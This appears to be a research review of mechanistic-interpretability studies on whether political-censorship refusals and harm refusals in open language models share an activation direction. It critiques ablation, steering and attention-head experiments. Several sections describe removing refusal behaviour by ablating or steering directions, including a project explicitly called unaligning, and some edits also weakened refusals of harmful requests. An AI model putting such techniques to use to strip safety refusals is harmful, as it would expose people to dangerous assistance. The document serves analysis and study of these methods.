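Researchers sometimes conflate two questions about specificity. A negative control tests whether ablating an unrelated direction has the same effect. A side-effect test measures what else changes when the direction of interest is ablated. Showing that little else changed requires side-effect tests, but Frank's evidence for specificity comes mainly from negative controls.

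Frank ablated three unrelated directions (sentiment, formality and a random one) at six layers in each of five models, giving 18 controls per model.

| Model | Refusals without ablation | Largest change under any control |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 17 of 72 (23.6%) | 2 prompts (2.8 points) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6 of 48 (12.5%) | 3 prompts (6.3 points) |
| GLM-4-9B | 5 of 48 (10.4%) | 2 prompts (4.2 points) |
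| Phi-4-mini | 3 of 48 (6.3%) | 4 prompts (8.3 points) |
| DeepSeek-R1 (7B) | 2 of 48 (4.2%) | 2 prompts (4.2 points) |

Frank reports that ablating the political direction eliminated refusal in every model, and concludes that the effect is specific. The contrast with the controls is clear in Qwen3-8B, but the other models refused so rarely that there was little refusal to eliminate. In DeepSeek-R1, a control changed as many answers as the model had originally refused. In Phi-4-mini, a control raised refusals from three to seven, a change of four prompts that Frank reports as one.

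Steering along a random direction can also change a model's behavior. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), it shifted the measured behavior of an OLMo model by 6.6 and 7.8 percentage points at two of the strengths tested. The intended direction had much larger effects, so the comparison was still informative, but the effect of one random direction is weak evidence about the effects of others. Testing several would better estimate how much an arbitrary disturbance of the same size changes the output.

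*From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) reports a more convincing ablation, of a behavior it calls derailing. The experiment divided the items in half and found a direction from each half. Ablation reduced derailing from 21 to 9 of 50 responses in one test and from 23 to 5 in the other. Ablating random directions left 19 and 23 cases, even though it changed the wording of most responses, so the intervention did take effect. The directions from the two halves had a cosine similarity of 0.82. The remaining cases suggest that the direction accounts for most of the behavior but not all.

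Tests for side effects need prompts that could reveal them. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) notes that many behaviors are undetectable in neutral text. For example, a model might keep its score in mathematics after losing its tendency to refuse dangerous requests, and only dangerous requests would reveal the loss. Before ablating, Frank removed the parts of the political direction that overlapped with mathematics, coding, reasoning, writing and safety, which should reduce side effects but does not measure them.

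### Whether the result extends to new topics

A direction may work only on the topic it was derived from. In Qwen3-8B, a direction Frank derived from Tiananmen prompts eliminated refusals on that topic, but one derived from prompts on eight political topics reduced refusals on a broader test only from 23.6% to about 18.4%. Frank suggests that averaging over many topics diluted the effect on each one.

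*How Alignment Routes*, Frank's later study, suggests another reason. Qwen3-8B refused nine of 120 prompts across 15 political categories, including all eight about Tiananmen, the only category it refused consistently. A direction found from many topics would therefore mostly reflect prompts that the model answers. If only the Tiananmen direction works well, the experiment supports a narrow representation of refusal about Tiananmen, but not of political refusal in general.

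Testing ablation on new prompts helps only if the model shows the behavior on them before ablation. Because Frank had chosen the ablation strength partly using test prompts, a follow-up used two separate Tiananmen prompts and eight prompts from the broader set. Qwen3-8B answered all ten even without ablation, so ablation could not reduce refusals. At two of the six layers, the ablated model refused one of the eight broader prompts. The follow-up therefore does not show that the original result generalizes, although Frank treats it as a successful replication.

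### Why cosines between directions mislead

Researchers also compare the directions for different behaviors. A cosine similarity near zero is weak evidence that the model handles two behaviors separately, because almost any two directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular.

Take two random unit vectors in d dimensions and rotate the space so that one of them lies along the first axis. Their cosine is then the first coordinate of the other vector. That vector has a squared length of 1, spread over d coordinates, so each squared coordinate averages 1/d. The typical size of the cosine is therefore

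1/√d

*Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents* (2026) derives the same formula and gets about 0.051 for 384 dimensions. For 4,096 dimensions, the formula gives 1/64, or about 0.016. Two unrelated directions would therefore have a cosine near zero by default. Real activations do not use all dimensions equally, so the cosines between directions for several unrelated topics would be a more realistic baseline than this formula.

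Perpendicular directions can also interact. If r·v = 0, ablating v leaves the component along r unchanged at that point in the model:

r·(h − (h·v)v) = r·h

The geometry at one layer cannot establish that two behaviors are independent, because later layers compute nonlinear functions of the whole activation vector. Wollschläger and colleagues found two refusal directions that were perpendicular, yet ablating either one weakened the other in later layers.

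A large cosine between two directions is harder to explain by chance. In *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*, Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026) studied models that produce both text and images. They found that a concept's text-derived and image-derived directions tended to be similar when each could steer the other medium. Even a large cosine can mislead if the directions are estimated from too few or unrepresentative prompts.

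In Frank's comparison of political and harm-refusal directions, the estimated similarity depended heavily on the number of prompt pairs. With eight pairs of harmful and harmless prompts, the two directions appeared closely aligned in Yi-1.5-9B, a model from the Chinese company 01.AI, with a cosine of 0.83. With 120 pairs, the cosine was 0.06. In GLM-4, the cosine at an early layer instead rose from −0.11 to 0.93. The harm-refusal directions estimated from the small and large sets were only weakly similar to each other, with cosines of 0.19 to 0.44.

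Frank attributes these reversals to small samples and recommends at least 60 to 90 pairs. Random subsets of the larger collection support this for GLM-4, where the 95% interval for the cosine was 0.50 wide with eight pairs and 0.27 wide with 90. For Yi, the interval was just 0.10 wide with eight pairs, far too narrow to explain a fall from 0.83 to 0.06. The content of the prompts probably mattered as well. The original eight pairs covered cybersecurity, violence and social engineering, while the larger set added subjects such as fraud, drugs and misinformation. A larger sample drawn from the same few subjects might not have corrected the estimate.

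### Detecting a topic and routing it to a response

Frank explains the results by separating detection from routing. Detection means a probe can read a concept from the activations. Routing is the learned process that connects a detected concept to a response, such as a refusal, a slanted answer or a factual one.

The main evidence is that models that detect political topics similarly well respond to them very differently. Probes recognized new political topics with 99.0% accuracy in Qwen2.5-7B and 94.8% in GLM-4. When Frank asked both models sensitive questions in Chinese, 94% of the Qwen model's answers contained propaganda and none of GLM-4's did. Yi also detected political content, but it refused none of the political prompts in English and 6.2% of them in Chinese. Frank considers Yi a case of detection without routing, but these figures cover only refusals, so Yi could still have given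 slanted answers.

Frank's political direction comes from a contrast of topics, so it is most directly a detection direction. Ablating it may stop a refusal by removing the input to the routing process without changing the routing itself. By Frank's definition, evidence of routing requires an intervention that changes the response but leaves detection intact, which Frank presents as a prediction to be tested. Frank also calls the framework descriptive and accepts that other internal arrangements could produce the same observations.

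Jiang's check could help show why an ablation stops refusals. Researchers could train a new probe on the edited activations and test it on topics left out of its training. If the probe still detects sensitive topics, the edit probably affected how the model uses that information. If the probe fails, the edit has removed at least the linearly readable form of the topic, and the refusals may have stopped for that reason alone.

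## Whether political refusal and harm refusal share a direction

Chat models often decline political questions and dangerous requests in nearly the same words. If one direction controls both refusals, ablating it to remove political censorship would also make the model comply with dangerous requests. If each refusal has its own direction, an edit could remove political refusal and leave harm refusal in place.

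Political refusal and harm refusal could also be partly separate. In Frank's framework, a model might detect danger and political sensitivity separately but route both to the same refusal.

### What each arrangement predicts

| How the refusals are related | What ablating one refusal's direction does to the other refusal |
|---|---|
| One shared direction | Stops it as well |
| Two independent directions | Nothing |
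| Separate triggers and a common mechanism | Anything from nothing to stopping it, depending on what the direction represents |

A simplified model shows why the common mechanism allows such different results. Let t_H stand for recognized danger, t_P for recognized political sensitivity and r for the decision to refuse, all perpendicular vectors of length 1. A refused harmful request then has the activation t_H + r, a refused political question has t_P + r, and an ordinary question has neither. Contrasting each kind of refused prompt with ordinary questions gives two directions, along t_H + r and t_P + r, and their cosine similarity is

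(t_H + r)·(t_P + r) / (√2 × √2) = 1/2

Ablating the harm direction from a refused political question leaves

(t_P + r) − ½(t_H + r) = t_P + ½r − ½t_H

The edit halves the refusal signal, so it might stop some political refusals but not others. Ablating a direction that contained only r would stop both kinds of refusal. Ablating one that contained only t_H would not affect political refusals, and would stop harm refusals only if the edit came early enough to prevent the model from computing r.

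A full test would ablate each direction in the same model and measure both kinds of refusal after each ablation. Each existing study did only part of this.

### An early attempt on Qwen2

In 2024, the developer Leonard Lin tried single-direction ablation on political refusals in Alibaba's Qwen2-7B-Instruct. Lin drafted sensitive questions with ChatGPT and Claude and kept about 95 that the model reliably refused. According to *An Analysis of Chinese LLM Censorship and Bias with Qwen 2 Instruct* (Lin, 2024), ablation reduced refusals from nearly 100% to about 20%. The overall score on a mixed set of general benchmarks fell slightly, from 0.435 to 0.429. The project, DECCP, adapted existing code for removing harm refusal, and Lin called it a proof of concept in its repository, *Evaling and unaligning Chinese LLM censorship*.

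DECCP showed that ablation could stop most of a model's political refusals, although many of the new answers repeated the official Chinese position. It did not show whether these refusals share a direction with harm refusals, because Lin did not report testing the edited model on harmful requests.

### Steering political refusals in Qwen3-Next

García-Ferrero and colleagues later used Lin's questions as part of the data for a larger experiment, which did measure both kinds of refusal. They first needed a way to identify refusals that contain no stock phrase. For each prompt x, they collected five answers, and a second model, GPT-OSS-20B, gave each answer a value z between −1 (answered) and 1 (refused). The refusal score is the average of these values, with more weight (w) on answers that the model considered more probable:

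c(x) = Σ w_k z_k

The prompt counts as refused if c(x) is above zero. The five answers were probably almost identical, because the model chose the most probable token at every step. Most of the variation in the score would then come from the judge, which sampled its verdicts at random.

The judge counts state-approved accounts, changes of subject and omissions as refusals. For example, the researchers class an answer that praises the Chinese government's management of the internet as a refusal. Their refusal rates therefore combine several forms of censorship and are not comparable with rates that count only explicit refusals. A direction found from these scores may represent slant as well as refusal.

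García-Ferrero and colleagues compared four ways of finding the direction. The simplest was difference in means, and the most elaborate was a weighted ridge estimator:

v ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹(μ_refused − μ_answered)

The two μ terms are average activations, with more weight on prompts with clearer scores. The covariance matrix Σ measures how much the answered prompts vary along each direction, and λ is a small constant that keeps the calculation stable. Multiplying by the inverse shrinks the difference along directions where answered prompts vary a lot.

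Suppose that refused and answered prompts differ by an average of 2 along each of two axes, and that the answered prompts have a variance of 4 along the first axis and 0.25 along the second. Difference in means weights the axes equally. The ridge estimator, ignoring λ, divides each difference by the variance along that axis, which gives 0.5 and 8, so its direction points almost entirely along the second axis. The first axis gets less weight because answered prompts typically vary by about 2 along it anyway.

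Of the other two estimators, one used only the weights and the other used only the ridge adjustment. The researchers tried all four on two datasets. The narrow set had 579 sensitive prompts about China and 562 general ones, and the broad set added more political prompts, along with prompts on mathematics, programming and everyday conversation. They tested the 80-billion-parameter Qwen3-Next reasoning model on 340 political prompts and 100 harmful requests.

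| Data | Estimator | Political refusals | Harm refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | None | 92% | 99% |
| Narrow | Difference in means | 33% | 81% |
| Narrow | Ridge | 27% | 82% |
| Narrow | Weighted | 55% | 91% |
| Narrow | Weighted ridge | 47% | 90% |
| Broad | Difference in means | 59% | 92% |
| Broad | Ridge | 67% | 87% |
| Broad | Weighted | 34% | 84% |
| Broad | Weighted ridge | 24% | 99% |

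With the weighted ridge estimator and the broad data, political refusals fell by 68 points and harm refusals did not fall. With the other seven combinations of estimator and data, harm refusals fell by 7 to 18 points. In six of those seven, harm refusals fell by about 0.2 to 0.3 points for every point that political refusals fell, as one would expect if the directions contained a component common to both kinds of refusal.

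The best combination also lowered accuracy on engineering questions from 77% to 68%, though most other benchmark scores changed by less than 4 points. García-Ferrero and colleagues considered a political refusal rate of 30% to 40% a reasonable target, because some of the prompts could count as harmful, for instance by inciting insurrection. The steered model refused only 24% of the political prompts, so it may have answered some that they would have wanted it to refuse.

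The same estimator and broad data gave less favorable results in two smaller models, where harm refusals also fell. In a 4-billion-parameter instruct model, which answers without separate reasoning, political refusals fell from 89% to 33% and harm refusals from 99% to 55%. In a reasoning model of the same size, political refusals fell from 81% to 35% and harm refusals from 98% to 78%.

The researchers suggest that the larger model can represent different kinds of refusal separately, while the smaller ones compress them into similar representations. This is plausible, but the comparison includes only one large model, which also has a different architecture. The number of steered layers and the steering strength also varied between models. The two small models differ considerably from each other, so size cannot be the only factor.

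### Why selective steering does not prove separate directions

All the steering in these results was additive. García-Ferrero and colleagues also had a version that first removed the existing component, but their automatic search for the best settings never chose it.

Additive steering can stop one kind of refusal but not another even if both depend on the same direction. Suppose a model refuses whenever the component along a single direction is above 1, and political prompts have a component of 2 while harmful requests have a component of 6. Subtracting 3 from both gives −1 and 3, so the model answers the political prompts and still refuses the harmful requests. Ablation would set both components to 0 and stop both refusals. Harm refusals that persist under additive steering could therefore be stronger along the same direction rather than dependent on a different one.

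This explanation fits some results better than others. If the only difference were the strength of the refusals, the estimators that reduced political refusals less should also have left harm refusals intact. But the best combination reduced political refusals the most without reducing harm refusals, so its direction probably contained less of whatever harm refusal depends on.

The researchers also added the same direction to make the 80-billion-parameter model refuse questions about politics around the world, such as whether Britain's National Health Service is collapsing. This raised refusals of these questions from 25% to nearly 50% with little effect on general prompts, and to 72% with a modest effect. Pushing the rate toward 100% made the model refuse most general prompts too. The direction thus seems to represent political content to some extent, but also to contain a more general tendency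 to refuse.

García-Ferrero and colleagues also question whether refusal depends on a single direction, because the vector they found has substantial entries in many dimensions. The ten largest entries account for only 1.9% of the total. This does not count against a single direction, because one direction can have non-zero entries in every dimension, just as a diagonal line on a page has both a horizontal and a vertical component.

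### Whether the training data built in the separation

The harmful prompts in the broad data set may have affected the result. García-Ferrero and colleagues write that they merged the data set with that of Cyberey and Evans, which includes several collections of harmful requests, but they do not say whether these requests went into the refused or the answered group.

If the harmful requests were in the group of answered prompts, the estimator would have separated the two kinds of refusal by design. Both groups would then contain refusals, so the subtraction would cancel part of what the two kinds of refusal share. The ridge adjustment would separate them further, because the difference between harmful and harmless prompts would add to the variance of the answered group, and the estimator would shrink any part of the direction that resembled that difference.

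The described method suggests the opposite, because it sorts prompts by refusal score and the model refuses nearly all harmful requests. If the harmful requests were in the refused group, the direction should have included some harm refusal, which would make the preserved 99% more surprising.

The published counts do not settle the question. The 1,497 political prompts and 3,712 others add up to the stated total of 5,209, so the total includes no additional harmful requests. But the sources listed for the second group add up to 4,062, so either some prompts were left out or a count is wrong.

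Neither the estimator nor the data alone was enough to produce the separation. The weighted ridge estimator reduced harm refusals to 90% with the narrow data, which had no such collections of harmful requests. With the broad data, the other three estimators reduced them to between 84% and 92%. Combining weighted ridge with the broad data worked in the 80-billion-parameter model but failed in both small ones. So the result must depend partly on how the large model represents the two refusals, even if the data made the separation easier to find.

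### Cosines between political and harm directions

Frank compared the two directions geometrically in five models. The political direction came from 24 sensitive prompts and 24 controls, and the harm direction from 120 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts.

| Layers | Qwen3-8B | DeepSeek-R1 (7B) | Phi-4-mini | Yi-1.5-9B | GLM-4-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4–6 | 0.02 | −0.03 | 0.02 | −0.14 | 0.93 |
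| 8–12 | 0.04 | −0.03 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.84 |
| 15–18 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.51 |
| 20–24 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.19 |
| 26–30 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.05 | −0.07 |

In four of the models, the two directions are nearly perpendicular at almost every depth. Frank calls these models modular and concludes that they handle political censorship independently of safety, at least at the level of single directions.

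Low cosines are weak evidence of independence in general, and Frank's are also limited because the political direction comes from a contrast between topics, and these models answered most of the political prompts in Frank's English tests. In the simplified model above, a political question that gets an answer has the activation t_P without r. The political direction is then t_P alone, and its cosine with t_H + r is zero even though a common mechanism exists. Frank's cosines are therefore good evidence that the models recognize danger and political sensitivity separately, but weak evidence about whether the refusals share a mechanism. Contrasting political prompts that a model refuses with ones it answers would be more informative.

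GLM-4 appears to be an exception, with a cosine of 0.93 in its early layers. But when Frank found the political direction from a broader set of prompts, the cosine at layer 6 fell to 0.16, with a 95% interval from −0.16 to 0.30. Frank suggests that the model reuses its safety detection only for narrow political topics.

The political direction may also be poorly estimated in GLM-4. When Frank resampled the prompts, the new political directions had cosines of only 0.55 to 0.80 with the original, compared with more than 0.95 in the middle and later layers of Qwen3-8B. The high cosine between the political and harm directions is also confined to the first half of the network. At that depth, a feature such as prompt length or grammatical form could produce it, if the sensitive and harmful prompts differed from their controls in the same way.

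### Ablating the harm direction in Qwen3-8B

A more direct test of the relationship is to ablate the harm direction and then ask political questions. Frank did this in Qwen3-8B, but the paper's conclusion doesn't match its data. Frank writes in the discussion that ablating the harm direction removes political censorship even though the two directions are nearly perpendicular, and suggests that the two kinds of refusal interact at the routing stage. Of the 48 answers collected after this ablation, none was accurate, 13% were partly factual, 23% avoided the question, and 35% were still refusals.

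The conclusion could still be right for some of the experiments. The 48 answers come from different ablation strengths, and Frank found that most refusals persisted at the lowest one. Stronger ablation may have stopped the refusals completely, but Frank does not report refusals for each strength.

Qwen3-8B refused nearly all prompts in Frank's Tiananmen tests. If it also refused nearly all of these prompts before the edit, a refusal rate of 35% afterward would be a large reduction. That would fit a mechanism shared by political and harm refusal that the harm direction only partly represents. But the edit also garbled 15% of the answers, so some of the reduction may come from general disruption of the model.

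The harm direction Frank ablated also seems to differ from the one described as nearly perpendicular to the political direction. The cosine near 0.05 is for the estimate from 120 pairs. Frank apparently ablated the early estimate from eight pairs, whose cosine with the political direction was between 0.14 and 0.45 in the middle layers of Qwen3-8B. That overlap would make an effect on political refusals less surprising.

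In GLM-4, DeepSeek-R1 and Phi-4-mini, ablating the harm direction had little visible effect on political answers. The number of evasive answers fell from six of 32 to five, and ablating the political direction reduced it to four. Frank treats DeepSeek-R1 and Phi-4-mini as fully independent cases, but these models censored so few answers that the experiment could hardly have detected an interaction.

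Frank cites the ablation results as evidence that editing the political direction does not disrupt safety behavior, but those results are answers to political prompts. The reverse test, which would measure how the edited models respond to harmful requests, is missing.

### Looking for the heads that trigger a refusal

If political refusal and harm refusal share a mechanism, it should have identifiable parts that contribute to both. *How Alignment Routes* looks for such parts among attention heads, the units that work in parallel within each attention step. Qwen3-8B has 1,152 of them. Frank proposes that one head in the middle of the network, the gate, reads the recognized topic and triggers refusal, and that later heads, the amplifiers, strengthen the signal.

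The main test swaps the activations of one head between a sensitive prompt s and a matched control prompt c. Frank had the model answer the control, then measured how improbable that answer was after each prompt. With ℓ for this improbability (the average negative log-probability per token), two quantities describe the effect of a head:

necessity = [ℓ(s) − ℓ(s, with the head's activations from c)] / [ℓ(s) − ℓ(c)]

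sufficiency = [ℓ(c, with the head's activations from s) − ℓ(c)] / [ℓ(s) − ℓ(c)]

Necessity is the share of the gap that disappears when the head behaves as it does on the control prompt. Sufficiency is the share that appears when the head behaves as it does on the sensitive prompt. A gate should have some of both, while an amplifier should have necessity but little sufficiency, because it only strengthens an existing signal.

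In *How Alignment Routes*, the best gate candidate in Qwen3-8B had a necessity of 1.13% and a sufficiency of 0.34%, averaged over 120 pairs. The effect is very small, since over 98% of the gap remains when the gate's activations come from the control prompt. It is probably not noise, because none of 10,000 random sign flips produced a combined effect as large, but Frank used this test on only ten heads, chosen by earlier screening.

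The improbability measure may reflect topic as well as refusal. The model wrote the answer for the control prompt, so the answer could be improbable after the sensitive prompt because it is about a different topic. Since Qwen3-8B answered most of the political prompts in this study, the difference in topic may account for much of the gap.

Frank then set the gate's output to zero and measured the contributions of later heads to a refusal. Five of the six tested heads contributed less and one contributed more. In a smaller check with 20 pairs, removing the gate reduced later contributions by 10.5% on average, compared with 3.9% for ten random heads at similar depths. The largest reduction for a random head was 7.7%, so the gate had a larger effect than any of them, though not by a wide margin.

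*How Alignment Routes* reports the same pattern in Phi-4-mini and Google's Gemma-2-2B, where the gate candidates had a necessity of 3.4% and 8.5%, respectively. Removing them weakened three of five later heads in Phi-4-mini and two of three in Gemma-2-2B. However, Frank studied political prompts in Qwen3-8B and harmful requests in the other two models. The results suggest that political refusal and harm refusal can be organized similarly in different models, but not that one model uses the same heads for both.

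The effects on generated text are less consistent. Human raters scored 33 of Phi-4-mini's responses to harmful requests in each condition. All 33 were refusals without intervention, 32 when Frank intervened on the gate alone, and 30 when the intervention covered five heads in the gate's layer. Intervening on ten heads across several layers reduced refusals to eight. In Gemma-2-2B, intervening on several groups of heads reduced refusals only from 30 of 30 to 29.

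Frank did not test whether disabling the gate in Qwen3-8B stops the model from refusing political questions. Steering all the activations at one layer did change the model's political refusals, but this can work without involving the gate in particular. Frank describes the gate as a trigger within a distributed process, not as a switch that controls the response, and the Phi-4-mini results support this more cautious description.

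### A separate political trigger

Yadav and colleagues tried to remove political content from a model's activations while leaving harmfulness in place. They collected 150 politically sensitive prompts and 150 prompts on other taboo subjects, then used a method called LEACE to erase the information that lets a linear classifier distinguish the two sets. Both sets contained prompts the researchers considered harmful, so the edit should have removed politics more than harmfulness. This is an advantage over contrasting political questions with ordinary ones.

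After the edit removed political information from two American models, refusals of political prompts fell from 63% to 15% for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and from 21% to 9% for OLMo 7B. These drops are consistent with a separate political trigger for refusal.

The result has two weaknesses. Yadav and colleagues exclude irrelevant or nonsensical responses before calculating the refusal rate, and they do not report how many of these responses the edit caused. The exclusions could affect the result, because Llama 3.1 8B gave such responses to 87% of the prompts in another part of the study. The researchers also did not test whether the edited models still refused harmful requests without political content. If those refusals also stopped, the edit damaged refusal in general.

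### A common mechanism behind other refusals

The clearest evidence for a common mechanism comes from non-political refusals. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) found directions for 11 categories of refusal in three chat models. The categories included hate speech, professional advice, questions that treat the model as a person, and requests too incomplete to answer. In Gemma-2-9B, the cosine between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, close to the 0.5 in the simplified model above.

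Adding almost any of these directions made the models refuse most prompts, including harmless ones. Joad and colleagues conclude that the directions all act as the same control, and that the choice of direction mainly affects how the model refuses. For example, the direction for questions that treat the model as a person made it emphasize that it was not human. The similar refusal rates are weaker evidence for a shared control than they seem, because differences between directions would not show up when a model refuses nearly everything.

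Ablation separated the categories better. Joad and colleagues report that ablating the safety direction stopped most safety refusals but left refusal rates of roughly 30% to 50% in the categories involving missing information or abilities. In a combined test, ablating a direction found from a mixture of all 11 categories reversed 70% to 87% of refusals, depending on the model, while ablating the safety direction alone reversed only 2% to 14%. Those low rates are hard to reconcile with their report that ablating the safety direction stopped most safety refusals, but ablating the mixed direction reversed far more refusals in all three models.

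The simplified model explains why mixing could help. Suppose there are 11 triggers, t_1 to t_11, all perpendicular to each other and to r. Averaging the 11 directions (before scaling) gives

m = r + (t_1 + … + t_11)/11

In m, each trigger shrinks to one eleventh of its size, while r keeps its full size because every category contains it. Ablating m from a refused prompt, t_i + r, leaves t_i − (t_1 + … + t_11)/11, which contains no r. A direction from a single category would remove only half of r from prompts in the other categories. Real activations don't fit this simplified model exactly, but it correctly predicts that directions from single categories transfer poorly and that a mixed direction works across categories.

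Two smaller pieces of evidence also suggest that refusals with different causes are only partly alike. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) compares refusals for lack of knowledge with refusals for safety, using 213 matched sets of prompts in six models. At every layer, the two kinds of refused prompt were less similar to each other than their matched controls were to each other. A forum post, *experiments on refusal shape in llms*, describes ablating a direction found from safety prompts. The model then accepted harmful prompts but still rejected prompts in a category labeled policy-related. The prompt sets were small and handmade, and the experimenters had no explanation for the result.

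None of the 11 categories that Joad and colleagues studied covers political censorship, and researchers have not documented strong political refusal in any of their three models. Their method would still suit the question. Researchers could find a mixed direction from many kinds of nonpolitical refusal in a model such as Qwen3-8B, ablate it, and ask the model about Tiananmen. If the political refusals stopped and the model still recognized the topic, political and nonpolitical refusal would very likely share a mechanism.

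## How a model recognizes a censored topic and selects its response

Once a model recognizes a restricted topic, it can refuse, deflect or give the official account. Recognizing the topic could be enough to determine which it does, or the choice could also depend on other information in the activations that an experimenter can change separately.

### One recognized topic, several responses

Frank had people label 32 Chinese-language answers to sensitive questions from each of four models. An answer could have more than one label. The probe column shows how accurately a probe recognized political topics left out of its training.

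| Model | Probe accuracy | Accurate | Slanted | Evasive | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.0% | 3% | 94% | 12% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (7B) | 93.8% | 0% | 78% | 41% | 0% |
| GLM-4-9B | 94.8% | 88% | 0% | 3% | 12% |
| Phi-4-mini | 99.0% | 34% | 9% | 59% | 0% |

This is only indirect evidence that recognition does not determine the response, because the probes and the answers come from different prompts. The labels also vary in reliability. Two human raters agreed perfectly on refusals (1.0) and fairly well on slant (0.79), but much less on evasion (0.40), so the difference between deflecting and answering is the hardest to study.

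Liu and colleagues tested recognition separately from response, using only the models' outputs. They asked four Chinese models, in Chinese, to label requests by their potential to mobilize people. One model refused. The other three labeled political criticism with little such potential as non-mobilizing 95.2% of the time, and they always labeled apolitical coordination as coordination. Some of the requests were ones the models would not help with, so mistaking criticism for mobilization probably doesn't explain most of those refusals. But a model may make this distinction only when asked to, and not use it when deciding whether to help.

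### From recognition to refusal in Qwen3-8B

According to *How Alignment Routes*, the signal for sensitive content in Qwen3-8B forms at layers 15 and 16, just before the proposed gate head at layer 17. The gate's attention concentrates on the politically relevant word in a sensitive prompt, but on punctuation in a control prompt with the same grammar. The later amplifier heads attend mostly to formatting and position. These attention patterns fit the proposed roles, but they show only where a head gets its information.

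The same word produced different scores at layer 16 depending on the sentence around it, so this model does more than match keywords to recognize a censored topic. *How Alignment Routes* found that refusal depends on more than whether the score passes a threshold.

In the much larger Qwen3-Next model, García-Ferrero and colleagues found that the component along their direction tracked refusal scores most closely at layer 42, deep in the network, with a correlation of 0.835. One would expect a late peak if their direction partly represents the response and not just the topic.

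All of this concerns the choice between refusing and answering. The diagram in *How Alignment Routes* also includes other responses, but the study describes that part as exploratory.

### Three directions in Qwen3.5-9B

A 2026 blog study by an individual researcher examined the other responses in one model, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B. It used three directions and 200 prompts in four classes. The first direction concerns whether the content is sensitive to the Chinese state, the second whether the model should refuse, and the third whether it should deflect or give the official line.

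Frank's results for the same model show that refusal alone would be a poor target for an edit, because there was almost no refusal to remove. Qwen3.5-9B answered all 16 sensitive prompts in Chinese, though two of the answers were short censorship scripts that resembled refusals. An automated judge gave its answers the maximum slant score of 5 on a 1-to-5 scale, but Frank did not check that score against human ratings.

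The blog study also varied how hard it pushed along the directions. Pushing too hard moved the model into another of its trained templates instead of bringing out facts.

Overlap between directions is one possible reason. Adding a multiple c of a direction v changes the component along another direction w by

c(v·w)

The study reports a cosine similarity of about 0.4 between its political directions and the harm-refusal direction. Adding 10 units along a political direction would therefore add about 4 along the harm-refusal direction, which might be enough to trigger a safety refusal. Some benign questions in the study received safety refusals. The overlap could explain these refusals if they occurred while the model was being steered toward censorship, but overly broad safety training could also cause them.

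The other possibility doesn't require any overlap. If training has made refusal, deflection and the official line the most likely responses to a sensitive question, making one of them less likely mainly makes the other two more likely. A factual answer appears only if it is the next most likely response. An experimenter who counted only refusals would see steady improvement as the intervention got stronger, even if the model was only replacing refusals with deflections or the official line.

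The study used one model and an average of 50 prompts per class, so it is better evidence that these responses can be separated than that other models organize them in the same way.

### Triggers that reach beyond China

In the same study, the model answered a question about Kosovo with the one-China reply, the stock statement of Beijing's position that Taiwan is part of China. China does not recognize Kosovo, which declared independence from Serbia in 2008, so the model may have been right, by its developer's standards, to treat the question as sensitive. Its mistake was to select a response about Taiwan.

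A trigger that represents disputed sovereignty in general would produce this error. Frank's prompts partly test for this because they pair each question about China with one about somewhere else. Tibet, for example, is paired with Western Sahara, another disputed territory. All nine models, including Qwen3.5-9B, averaged close to 1 for pro-Beijing slant on the paired questions, so a territorial dispute alone does not seem to trigger the official line. The average could still mask occasional errors, since one fully slanted answer among 32 neutral ones would raise it by only about 0.125.

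A question's tone might also trigger refusal. Frank wrote the questions at four levels, from neutral to provocative, and concludes that Chinese models refuse by topic while Microsoft's Phi-4-mini refuses only the harsher wordings. The evidence for Phi-4-mini is weak, because it refused none of the 32 English prompts and the Chinese set contained only the two harshest levels. The experiment therefore could not show whether the model would also refuse neutral questions in Chinese.

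### Whether censored topics share a direction

The blog study also found a separate direction for each censored topic in Qwen3.5-9B. Their cosines with each other were between 0.91 and 0.98. To see what such values mean, suppose each topic's direction is the sum of a common part s and a topic-specific part u, and that the topic-specific parts are equally long and perpendicular to s and to each other. The cosine between two topics is then

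|s|² / (|s|² + |u|²)

A cosine of 0.91 means the common part accounts for 91% of the squared length. Ablating the direction for one topic should therefore weaken the signal for all the others.

The common part may not be about censorship, however. If the researcher compared every topic with the same neutral prompts, anything unusual about those prompts would affect every direction. Every direction could also reflect China as a subject, because all the sensitive questions concern it. Directions for uncensored Chinese subjects, such as food or geography, would provide a baseline. If their cosines with the censored-topic directions were also above 0.9, the high values would be little evidence that the common part represents censorship.

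In Frank's ablations in the older Qwen3-8B, the Tiananmen direction worked far better than the one from eight topics. This seems to suggest the opposite, but the two directions were tested differently.

| Direction found from | Refusals on Tiananmen prompts | Refusals on the broad set |
|---|---|---|
| Tiananmen prompts | about 100% → 0% | not clearly reported |
| Eight topics | not reported | 23.6% → about 18.4% |

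The different starting points explain part of the gap. On the broad set, the model refused 17 of 72 prompts, so refusals could fall by at most 23.6 points. Frank describes the actual fall as about 4 points, although the reported rates differ by 5.2 points, or roughly four prompts. That is only about a fifth of the refusals, so the starting points cannot explain the whole gap.

Differences in method probably contributed too. The Tiananmen result comes from a search over several ablation strengths at 12 layers, while the figure for the eight-topic direction comes from a single layer. The paper doesn't report the ablation strength for that figure, and if it was too weak, a good direction could have looked ineffective.

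According to the paper's methods section, the political direction in the Tiananmen experiment came from 24 sensitive prompts on six topics, and about a third of the prompts were about Tiananmen. A later passage, however, calls it a single-topic direction. If the methods section is right, the comparison is between six topics and eight, and the number of topics is unlikely to explain the difference.

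The control prompts may matter more than the number of topics. In the eight-topic set, the counterpart to the Tiananmen crackdown is the 1970 shooting of students at Kent State University in Ohio. If Frank subtracted the activations for such counterparts, that would have canceled much of what the model represents about state violence and protest, leaving a direction that mostly represents China, which the model can discuss without refusing.

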